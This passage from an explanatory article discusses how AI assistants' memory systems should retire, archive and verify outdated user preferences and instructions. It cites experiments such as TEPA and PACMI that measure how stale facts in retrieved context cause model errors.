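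The experiment exaggerates the effect for real assistants, because a fixed program, not a language model, acted on the memories. In a similar test with user preferences, a system that kept every memory scored 13.8% after preferences were reversed, a system with no memory scored 83.7%, and a version of TEPA that tried out new records before using them scored 87.2%. Revoking old preferences removed the harm, but over the whole test this version of TEPA did no better than the system with no memory, perhaps because recent feedback already contained the answer.

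TEPA also needs old and new information to share a key. Name labels for a school jumper and a rule about meetings don't share one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, deal with this by linking records that depend on each other, much as Doyle's truth maintenance system did. Each record is active, in need of verification, kept only as history, or superseded. When Bridget's son starts school, "her son attends nursery" becomes superseded, and the meeting rule that depends on it needs verification.

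A change can also affect records that are linked to it indirectly. In the paper's example, a hotel sells out, so the record of its availability is superseded. A claim based on that record then needs verification, and a decision that used the claim is marked as history. Marking an instruction as history would be too drastic if it had another reason behind it, because PACMI, unlike Doyle's program, doesn't check for other reasons. Marking it for verification is a sensible compromise, because the assistant can then check for them.

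PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the best alternative. However, Wang and colleagues supplied the links themselves, and a real assistant would have to work them out. Without the step that passes changes along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance. A separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact mattered much more, since without it the system got 50 of 100 such questions wrong instead of 3.

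The same test shows why the assistant should archive a retired instruction instead of overwriting it. A system that overwrote old memories correctly answered 42% of questions about the past, while PACMI correctly answered all of them.

### Keeping retired instructions out of the prompt

Archived items can still cause errors if the software shows them to the model alongside current ones. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked two models 74 questions, each with four short statements. When the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the old version. The researchers had told the models in the prompt that later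 statements replace earlier ones.

Age may not be the only reason the models favored the old statements. Many of those statements were true, while the updates were invented. One update, for example, named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so a model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have relied on what it learned in training. A model wouldn't have learned Bridget's old preferences that way.

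Other tests also favour leaving old items out. In *When Old Facts Return* (2026), a model answered 95.4% of questions correctly when it saw only current facts, but 84.6% when the text said that a value "was A; is now B". In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), telling a model to use the most recent dated entry raised correct answers only from 62.9% to 65.4%, while retrieving only current facts gave 84.2%. In *StaleBench* (2026), when the entries showed no dates, two systems that ranked the same statement first for all 468 questions differed in accuracy by 65.6 percentage points because of the other text they retrieved.

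The software should therefore have two ways to read memory. When Bridget asks for help with next week's calendar, the software should give the model only the instructions in force and any doubtful ones, clearly marked as needing a check. When she asks about last spring, the model can search the archive as well.
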